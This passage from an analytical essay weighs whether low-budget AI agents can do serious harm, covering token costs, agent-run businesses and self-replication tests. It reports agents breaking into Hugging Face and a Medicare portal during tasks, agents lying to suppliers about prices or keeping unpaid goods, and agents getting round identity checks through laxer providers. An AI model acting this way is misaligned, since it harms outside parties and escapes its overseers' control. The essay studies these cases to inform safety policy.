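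OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face incident the day after it made the connection, and it gave METR more than a thousand complete records of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that it relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the records, and that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. It did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings. METR has since called for independent investigations that go further. According to The Decoder, it wants them to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

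The companies also paused work beyond the tests. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it halted training and use of the main model and everything derived from it. On 29 July it found one more copy still running. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary, lists a temporary halt in training among Anthropic's responses. OpenAI has also changed its rule for alarms, so its teams should now pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule the test would probably have stopped on 27 June, unless staff had quickly judged the alarm to be harmless.

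There is less evidence on compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive decided against suing and asked OpenAI for 100 million dollars' worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The request doesn't show that OpenAI paid, but it makes sense only because OpenAI could afford to, and nobody would ask the same of the man behind MJ Rathbun. The authorities also know whom to question. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a United States Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

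Shavell's theory of the judgment proof predicts that OpenAI would have been careful, because it could expect to pay for the harm. But the theory assumes that people know how likely an accident is. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' earlier activity and misjudged what it might lead to. Wealth makes harm easier to repair, but the prospect of a large bill does little to correct that kind of mistake.

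### How long the response took

All these remedies depend on somebody finding out, and the laboratories were slow to do so.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the laboratory found out | When it told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |

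Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI finally learned the cause through an alarm about the agents' activity inside OpenAI. It believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

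The laboratory took longest to notify the victim in the Medicare case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the access in August but waited until 10 September, 84 days after the event, to write to a publicly listed email address. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have given notice sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on the delay, and adds that the investigation would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

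Amazon's outage was different because the damage was to Amazon's own service. A firm has a strong incentive to notice when its agent breaks something the firm owns. When the damage falls on a stranger, the firm may learn of it only by reading its agents' records, and the stranger may not learn of it at all. A small principal's agent can be easier to catch. Shambaugh, for example, learnt of the attack on him from the agent itself.

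Slow detection matters less when someone can undo the harm. Companies can replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. But nobody can make copied data secret again, and pausing the agents doesn't undo what they have already done. Responding well is therefore a better defence against small accidents, which a firm can learn from, than against a single very large one.

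### Which incidents come to light

Most of these incidents come from tests at AI laboratories, which are unusual because they involve unreleased models with their safeguards switched off and often explicit instructions to attack something. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, although they show that the risk is real. After the incident, OpenAI also ran experiments to measure how readily its models would compromise infrastructure outside their task. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models worked with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. If this preliminary result holds, the same model would be far safer in an ordinary firm. But a rate a hundred times lower would still produce as many incidents if firms ran a hundred times as many agents.

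The unusual tests do not fully explain this behaviour, because it also occurred during ordinary tasks. The Medicare agent was looking up statistics. In May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent in training was asked to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, and it tried unsuccessfully to break into another system to get them. Missing files and refused requests are common in office work. However, both agents were still under a laboratory's control, and it is not clear how often the versions that companies buy would behave this way.

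The known cases are a skewed sample, because many agent accidents probably never become public. OpenAI searched for unauthorised activity by its agents and has told more than 100 organisations about what it found. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls Hugging Face the most severe case it has identified, so the others are presumably milder, and few of them would have made the news on their own. The public learnt about the Kiro incident because employees spoke to a newspaper. Most firms have no duty to report an agent's accident, though Australia is considering one for cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Hobbyists seldom have anyone to audit their agents, so their accidents usually become known only if a victim complains.

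A count of published incidents cannot show whether large or small principals cause more harm, because firms can only report the incidents they find. Anthropic found its six runs by checking 141,006 records. A firm with the same number of agents and accidents would have nothing to report if it had not checked its records.

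## What a small budget buys

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used OpenAI's computing power, whereas a hobbyist has to buy computing power at public prices. The third premise of the resource argument, that serious harm takes more resources than a small principal has, therefore depends partly on those prices and how fast they fall.

### The cost of a completed task

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. They charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, including its reasoning, than for input tokens, which it reads. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemises the AI work behind it, gives OpenAI's rates for the GPT-6 Sol model as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

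Suppose that an agent using this model reads 2 million tokens and writes 0.2 million each time it attempts a task. The input costs $4 and the output $2, so an attempt costs $6. The hobbyist pays for failed attempts too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, whatever happened before, the average number of attempts *N* satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − *s*)*N*, because there is always a first attempt and a 1 − *s* chance of having to start again. This gives *N* = 1/*s*, and so:

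**cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate**

If half the attempts succeed, a completed task costs $12, and $200 a month buys about 17 of them. If token prices fell to a fifth, a completed task would cost $2.40 and the same budget would buy about 83.

The success rate matters as much as the token price. A model with half the token price that succeeded only 20% of the time would cost $3 per attempt and $15 per completed task, so the hobbyist would do better with the more expensive model.

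The example probably overstates the cost of input. An agent works in many steps, and at each step the model rereads most of the same material. Providers store this repeated input and charge much less for it, $0.20 per million tokens for GPT-6 Sol. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, assumes that 99.2% of an agent's input is repeated in this way. On that assumption, the $4 of input would cost about 43 cents and a completed task $4.86, so $200 would buy about 41 tasks.

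The example ignores the time it takes to check whether an attempt worked. If checking takes the hobbyist 15 minutes and he values his time at $20 an hour, each attempt costs him $11 and $200 covers only nine completed tasks. A fivefold fall in token prices would raise that to 16, far short of 83, because checking would take just as long. A reckless principal doesn't check, so he gets the full benefit of cheaper tokens, but also failures he never notices.

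### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of the fall in AI prices run from 7% a year to 900-fold a year. They differ mainly in what they hold constant.

The highest estimates of how fast AI prices fall come from following the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score on a benchmark, or standard test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with the price per token on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the price of reaching other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was less sure they would last.

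A lower price per token doesn't save money if a model needs a thousand times as many tokens. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a newer report for Epoch, therefore measured the total cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

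The fall in costs may be slowing. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper article on the Epoch report, costs fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Even the slower rate cuts costs nearly fivefold each year. But an exam question is a much smaller job than an agent's task, so cheaper answers to exam questions may not mean cheaper agent tasks.

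Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured prices across the whole market rather than only for the cheapest models. Statistical agencies often track each product's own price over time. By that method, AI model prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. To capture that improvement, Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from benchmark results, and found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%.

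Part of that uncertainty comes from the benchmarks. Some models may have seen the questions during training, which would make them look more capable than they are. When Zhu dropped six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall in prices was slower.

The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period, so the whole improvement came from better models. The hobbyist's cost per attempt stays about the same while his success rate goes up. This helps most with tasks that agents almost never complete. At $6 an attempt, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% cuts the cost of a completed task from $600 to $12. For tasks that agents already complete half the time, even perfect success would only halve the cost.

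Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task and concluded that "the data do not establish" a decline. This is weak evidence that there was no decline, because he had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to earlier months. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest for their performance, so he says they cannot test Epoch's result.

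Two other studies give estimates between these extremes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) also tracked the cost of a fixed level of benchmark performance, and Zhu reports its estimate as a five- to tenfold fall each year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

The last column below shows how long each rate would take, if it continued, to produce the fivefold fall that raises the number of tasks from 17 to 83.

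| Study | What it follows | Rate of fall | Time to fall fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 times a year | 3 to 9 months |
| Roodman | Total cost of reaching a fixed score | 13 times a year | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of fixed performance | 5 to 10 times a year | 8 to 12 months |
| Du | Token prices by class of model | Half in 1.10 or 1.55 years | 2.6 or 3.6 years |
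| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, across the market | 40% a year | 3 years |

The studies of fixed performance are more relevant to the resource argument, because someone who wants an agent to do a particular harmful thing needs the cheapest model that can do it, not the average one. The fastest rates of price decline are not a safe assumption, though. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A shortage could push prices up for a time. But freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so no single provider can keep an ability expensive for long.

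### Longer jobs and bigger bills

The price of any given ability is falling, but the bills for the most capable models have been rising. Part of the progress at the frontier came from spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that frontier progress on GPQA Diamond was 48% faster before adjusting for cost than after. The difference was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and 14% on AIME, a maths competition.

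Redwood Research argues that people misread these rising bills, and that models cost more per task because they complete longer tasks. It compares the cost with human wages at each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. At that length, current models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and the share has not risen as models have improved.

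At 3% of the human cost, $200 buys work that would cost about $6,700 from people. If a skilled person charges $100 an hour, the hobbyist can afford two hours of that person's time each month, or the equivalent of 67 hours from an agent. This saving applies only to tasks the agent can do, however cheap its tokens are. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, in November 2026 the organisation tested six models on its own staff's work, including the two at the top of its capability ranking, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

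### Two expensive projects

Epoch AI's work on unsolved mathematics shows how quickly a low success rate multiplies the price of a solution. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 he considered important and difficult. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes giving five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

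Only GPT-6 Astra solved anything. Its two solutions cost $218 and $247, but the whole run, including the other 66 attempts, cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. On $200 a month, the hobbyist would need more than four years to pay for one solution.

Epoch then made further attempts with the same model, many with larger budgets. These brought the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The successful attempts themselves cost between $47 and $1,384, and three of the five problems needed more than the original $300. Epoch also made 172 attempts on the problems it did not solve, so paying for more attempts did not lead to solutions for most of the problems.

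Most of that money went on finding out which problems the model could solve. The model solved Problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, so anyone who had known this beforehand could have paid for the solution within a month or two on a hobbyist's budget. A rich organisation's search can therefore lower the cost for everyone else. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs and are now free to read. The same could happen with a dangerous technique if whoever found it published it.

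Requiring a proof in Lean also added to the cost. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. A hobbyist could skip the Lean proof, but would then have to find a mathematician to check the ordinary one.

The second project, an ordinary but very large piece of engineering, moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, made the change because many of its crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes that Rust prevents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes rewriting the original 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 copies of Claude at once. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

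The agents used 5.9 billion fresh input tokens, 72 billion repeated ones and 690 million output tokens to help one engineer do what looks like a team's work. At public prices, those tokens would cost around $165,000, or nearly 69 years of the hobbyist's budget. At the same average cost, $200 would pay for about 650 lines of code. The same number of tokens would cost about $33,000 at GPT-6 Sol's rates, but a cheaper model might need more tokens or fail altogether.

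Sumner did not have to pay for the tokens. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Willison remarked that free tokens are a perk of working at Anthropic. Anthropic also gave Sumner a version of Claude Fable 5 before its release. Redwood's 3% ratio does not fit this project, because it would mean the three engineers cost $5.5 million for the year.

Much of what made the port work could not be bought. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, so the agents could easily tell whether their code worked. For every Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, which raised both the cost of each attempt and its chance of success. Sumner knew the software thoroughly and spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows. Early on, he had to change the agents' instructions because several were disrupting one another's work by running conflicting commands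 in the same copy of the code. A hobbyist with $165,000 but without the tests or the knowledge would probably have got much less for the money.

### Absolute and relative reach

Both projects were far beyond a budget of $200 a month in 2026, but if prices keep falling, hobbyists may fairly soon be able to afford work that only a well-funded laboratory can do today. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman found, the Bun port would cost about $1,000 after two years, although nobody has shown that the rate applies to this kind of work.

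Whether falling prices make the hobbyist more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. His absolute reach is what his agent can bring about, regardless of what others can do. His relative reach is how that compares with the reach of the people who compete with him or try to stop him. Falling prices increase his absolute reach but not necessarily his relative reach, because richer principals benefit from them too. If the price of a completed task fell from $12 to $2.40, the hobbyist could buy about 83 tasks a month instead of 17, and a firm with $2 million a month could buy about 833,000 instead of 167,000. The firm would still buy 10,000 times as many.

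Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that freely available rivals threaten leading developers less than people suppose, because those developers produce smarter models and also make any given level of performance cheaper. The largest buyers are also increasing their budgets. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that goes on serving customers, including some hobbyists, but somebody whose budget stays at $200 still falls further behind the largest buyers every year.

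The evidence is mixed on whether someone with a small budget also falls behind in the quality of work they can buy. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA Diamond had levelled off for models under a fixed cost limit and was slower in the lower price ranges. On SWE-bench Verified and AIME, performance improved at a similar rate whatever the budget, so people with small budgets seem to be keeping pace, at least in programming.

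Some harms depend only on absolute reach because they take a fixed amount of work and nobody is competing to prevent them. Examples include publishing a lie about someone, leaking a private file, and sending abusive messages to a thousand strangers. A harmful project that takes 50 completed tasks would use up three months of the hobbyist's budget at $12 a task, but less than three weeks of it at $2.40. The victim is harmed just as much even if a large firm could have done the same thing 10,000 times. For harms like these, falling prices steadily weaken the third premise.

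Other harms require an agent to beat competitors or opponents. To corner a market, it has to outspend the other traders, and to swing a national election, it has to persuade more voters than the rival campaigns do. The radical forms of human disempowerment that Bales considers would require overpowering governments and large firms, which also have agents. Cheaper tokens give a hobbyist little advantage in these cases, and the third premise is much better supported.

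Attacks on a particular person or organisation fall in between, because their success depends on that victim's defences. In a simple model, an attacker who puts *a* completed tasks into the attack succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*), where *d* is the number the defender puts into protection. If a hobbyist uses 17 tasks against a defender's 170, the attack has about a 9% chance of success. If prices then fall fivefold, the same budgets buy 83 tasks and about 830, and the chance stays at about 9%. But if the defender still uses only 170, it rises to 33%. Real break-ins don't fit the model so neatly, since one overlooked flaw can matter more than any amount of effort, but the same reasoning shows that falling prices most expose people who do not buy more protection as it gets cheaper.

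Each year it costs less to have an agent write a proposed change to matplotlib, but volunteers like Shambaugh still have to read it.

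## Agents that earn money and open accounts

In the calculations so far, the hobbyist's budget is fixed at $200 a month. It could grow if his agent sold something and spent the proceeds on running more copies of itself. The agent's earnings are the second term of the sum in the first section, and in time they could exceed everything its principal gave it.

### When an agent can outgrow its principal

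Suppose that one copy of an agent brings in *y* dollars a day, costs *c* a day to run, and needs *k* dollars of working capital for such things as stock, deposits and unpaid invoices. Each copy makes *y* − *c* a day. If all of that goes into starting new copies, which need *k* each, then:

**daily growth rate of the funds = (*y* − *c*) / *k***

The agent can outgrow its principal only if *y* is greater than *c* and there is demand for what the extra copies sell.

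In this invented example, a copy of an agent costs $20 a day to run and has $300 in working capital. If it earns $15 a day, it loses $5 a day and runs out of money in 60 days. If it earns $30 a day, its capital grows by 3.3% a day and doubles in about 21 days (ln 2 / ln 1.033). At that rate, $300 would become about $47 million in a year.

Demand would run out before anything like that happened. If customers will spend only $3,000 a day on what the copies sell, 100 copies are enough to serve them all, and the agent reaches that number in about 140 days. After that, each new copy takes sales from the others. As the number of copies approaches 150, income per copy falls towards the $20 a day it costs to run one, and growth stops. The agent would still have about $45,000 of working capital, 150 times what it started with.

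Competition would probably stop it sooner. Anyone can rent the same model, so if a $300 investment earns $10 a day, other people will make the same investment until the profit disappears. For this reason, Narayanan doubts that an AI could count on running a successful company. If cheaper tokens cut the running cost to $10, a copy earning $15 would become profitable, but competitors' costs would fall too, and they could lower their prices.

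A marketplace or bank that suspects a bot is using an account may close the account and freeze the money in it. If each copy has a chance *q* of losing its account and capital on any given day, growth falls to roughly (*y* − *c*)/*k* − *q*. In the profitable example, growth would stop if accounts lasted 30 days on average. Payment checks can also prevent growth from starting, because an agent that cannot open an account has to use a person's.

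### Simulated vending machines

Much of the evidence on whether agents can make a profit comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives agents businesses to run. Its founders' first test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), had agents run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, it could not stock the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist, and announced by email that the business was closing. It then sent an emergency complaint about "unauthorized fees".

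Today's models do far better on a harder version. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location, finds suppliers by searching the web, and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515.

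Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives the cost of running three of the models for the simulated year. The last column below shows the result of applying the growth formula to these figures, with the $500 treated as working capital and the profit spread evenly over the year.

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model | Daily growth rate |
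|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | 4.5% |

The cost figure for GPT-6 Sol may be too low. Andon Labs says models average 60 to 100 million output tokens in a run, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at GPT-6 Sol's public price. Even at $1,000, the growth rate would be 7.1%. If the simulation matched reality, a hobbyist could put $500 into a vending machine run by GPT-6 Sol and have enough for a second one in about two weeks.

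GPT-6 Sol's growth rate is unrealistic, partly because the agent gets a machine without buying it and restocks it without paying anyone. If a machine cost $3,000 and a person charged $40 a visit to restock it twice a week, the growth rate would fall to about 0.8% a day, and the agent would need more than four months to earn enough for a second machine.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, has agents manage a network of vending machines, where every restock requires a paid site visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that controlled stock by fixed rules. Such a program costs almost nothing to run, so an AI agent would struggle to compete with an owner who used one.

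Competition also lowered profits in Andon Labs' own tests. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 ran machines at the same location, their final balances were 12% to 27% lower than when each ran alone. Only three machines were competing, and far more would compete if the business were an easy way to make money.

Some of the profits came from cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In the terms of the first section, these agents took resources as well as earning them. A real supplier could stop deliveries or sue, so such an agent's income might fall after a good start. The best models still earn far less than the machine could make. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000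 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

### Shops with real customers

Real shops have done much worse. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend 1* explains why the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only noted the request. It priced tungsten cubes, which had become a fad among the staff, below what it had paid for them. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. After an employee questioned the discount, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

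In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop stopped losing money in most weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent could also see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, which reduced discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the second agent.

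This is the best documented case of an agent making a profit by selling things to real people, but the agent depended heavily on humans. They delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and approved each purchase, because the agent had no way to pay for anything. When it was about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, a staff member pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Its customers were Anthropic's own employees, who were curious about it. The same setup failed badly in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents there started with $1,000 and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

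The sums were also small. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in operation. Their sales totaled just over $14,000 before costs, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to full-sized businesses and gave Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, a shop in an expensive part of San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the shop came with $100,000, a corporate credit card, and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. After five months, just over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of the AI alone at about the same.

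That works out at roughly $130 a day in revenue, against $130 for the model and $250 in rent, before staff or stock. Luna's pricing did not help, since it charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. But rent alone was almost twice the revenue, so better pricing would not have been enough without many more customers.

The other business is a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April 2026 and is run by an agent called Mona. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-off setup costs. Setup costs do not explain all of the spending. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli news report, says that Mona spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 while running on its first model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ordered 120 eggs although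 the café had no stove. Andon Labs then switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders.

But the café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the tokens cost at least as much as it takes in. On those days, *y* is no greater than *c* even if the coffee, staff and building cost nothing.

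A human manager might also have lost money on these businesses, since both were new and Andon Labs wanted to learn from them more than to make a profit. Luna gave staff no warnings for 27 late arrivals, and Petersson pointed out that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. The losses also don't show that agents cannot earn money in businesses without rent or employees, such as selling something online, which a hobbyist's agent would be more likely to do.

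### Freelance work and a famous chatbot

The most direct test of whether agents can earn money online is the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released in October 2025. They collected 240 projects, worth over $140,000 in total, that freelancers had been paid to do in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decided whether an agent's work was good enough for a client to accept. The best agent at the time, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this early result is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

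Even a 2.5% success rate might have been enough to make a profit on paper. The projects paid about $580 on average, so if the successes were typical, each attempt would bring in about $15. An attempt costs $6 in the previous section's example, although a long design project would probably cost more. But 39 out of every 40 clients would receive unacceptable work, and because freelance marketplaces publish ratings, the agent would soon stop getting offers.

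The most famous case of an AI becoming rich is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey ran on X. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts, and people sent some of it to the bot's wallet. The bot promoted the coin, whose total value rose to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the bot's holdings became worth more than $1 million on paper.

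Almost all of this money came from gifts and from speculation that raised their value. Truth Terminal did not sell a service, so its fortune is weak evidence about the growth condition. A thousand copies would not have attracted a thousand times as much money, because it drew attention as the only one of its kind. But Truth Terminal does show that an agent can receive far more than its running costs without being good at business.

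### Accounts and computing power

An agent with money still has to open accounts and rent computers before it can run more copies of itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined these steps in *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. The paper split self-replication into getting money and computing power, getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there.

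Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models AISI tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. When AISI counted only the hardest version of each, the number fell to 9. The models could rent servers from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves. They had trouble passing financial services' identity checks and setting up copies of themselves that would keep running reliably.

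Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰, which passes one half once the success rate *s* of a single attempt reaches about 7%. A rate that low is good enough if a failed attempt only uses up tokens. But a bank that rejects a forged application may block the applicant, so an agent might not get ten attempts at an identity check.

In December 2025 AISI reported that the success rate in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It also cautioned that an attempt at self-replication would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests take place in simplified, controlled environments, while real services have staff and software looking for suspicious accounts. An agent would also need to complete every step. If there were four steps and it had an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would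 complete all four 13% of the time. AISI's figures predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models now leading Vending-Bench 2, so they probably understate what agents can do in such tests today.

A hobbyist's agent may not need to replicate in AISI's full sense. If it uses a rented model, it doesn't have to obtain the weights, because any paid account with the same provider gives access to the same model. It could also download a free model. In both cases, unless the agent steals computing power, the hard part is paying for it without getting cut off.

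The experiments in San Francisco and Stockholm show how much depends on the kind of account. According to *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the AI agent Luna took five minutes to set up profiles on LinkedIn and two other job sites and post a vacancy. About a hundred people applied. Some of those it interviewed did not realise they were talking to an AI.

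In Sweden, many of the companies that Mona contacted asked for BankID, a digital identity tied to a person's national identity number, which an AI cannot have. Instead of looking for the cheapest electricity, Mona signed a three-year contract with the energy company Vattenfall because it did not ask for BankID. The identity check therefore made the café more expensive to run but did not stop Mona. When Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number in Anthropic's security tests, it also succeeded by finding a provider with looser rules. This becomes harder only if nearly all providers apply the same checks.

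### What a permitted purchase can bring

A spending limit is not enough to keep an agent within its principal's means, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. In their example, a task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated server that can only read data. The agent buys a server within the price limit, and the payment and delivery records are correct. But the server comes with an administrator credential and can act on outside networks. The agent now has far more authority than anyone meant to give it, even though it has broken no spending rule.

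Cloud companies know about part of this problem. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires one permission to start a server and another to attach a particular identity to it. Zhu and Wang want a check that works for every provider and every kind of resource, including accounts, credentials and other agents.

A monitor cannot reliably tell an agent's dangerous purchases from its harmless ones by looking only at the transaction. Suppose that two purchases produce the same record, but one returns a harmless server and the other returns administrator access. A monitor that sees only the record must give the same answer both times. If it approves, it lets the dangerous purchase through, and if it refuses, it blocks the harmless one. To tell them apart, it has to inspect what each purchase returned.

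Some ways of gaining authority cost nothing. An agent allowed one helper could sign up under four names and get four for free. It could also buy a service, get a refund and keep the credential that gives it access. Both leave its net spending at zero, so even a one-cent limit would not prevent them. Rules about money also cannot express some sensible restrictions, such as letting an agent read confidential data or publish on the web, but not both.

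Zhu and Wang's solution puts a separate program, a broker, between the agent and whatever it acquires. The broker holds a new resource in quarantine, checks with the provider what the resource can do, and compares this with everything the agent already has. If the combination is acceptable, the agent can use the resource indirectly, without ever seeing the real credential. The broker checks again each time the agent uses the resource. In their tests, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

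Those results show that the design works as intended on cases the researchers chose, but not how it would work with a real provider whose records are incomplete. Zhu and Wang examined five sources of existing documentation and found no single item that supplied all the information the broker would need. They also assume that every acquisition goes through the broker. A careful company might build such a system anyway, but a hobbyist who turns off his agent's permission prompts is unlikely to.

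How much this matters to the resource argument depends on whose account the agent uses. An administrator credential for a hobbyist's own cloud account gives the agent control of his few files and lets it spend what his card allows. If he uses the agent at work, the same $20 purchase could give it control of his employer's servers and customer data.

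## Employees who lend agents their employer's access

An employee can also give an agent that kind of access in a few seconds. The agent doesn't have to buy anything, and often nobody else at the firm finds out.

### How the access passes to the agent

Suppose a sales manager signs up for an AI tool to help with her follow-up emails and connects it to her work mail and the firm's customer database. Most such connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to her account in another without revealing her password. She sees a list of the requested permissions and clicks "Allow". The mail service then issues the tool a token, a string of characters that the service accepts in place of a password. The token may expire within hours, but the tool usually also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new one, so the connection can stay open for years after that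 one click.

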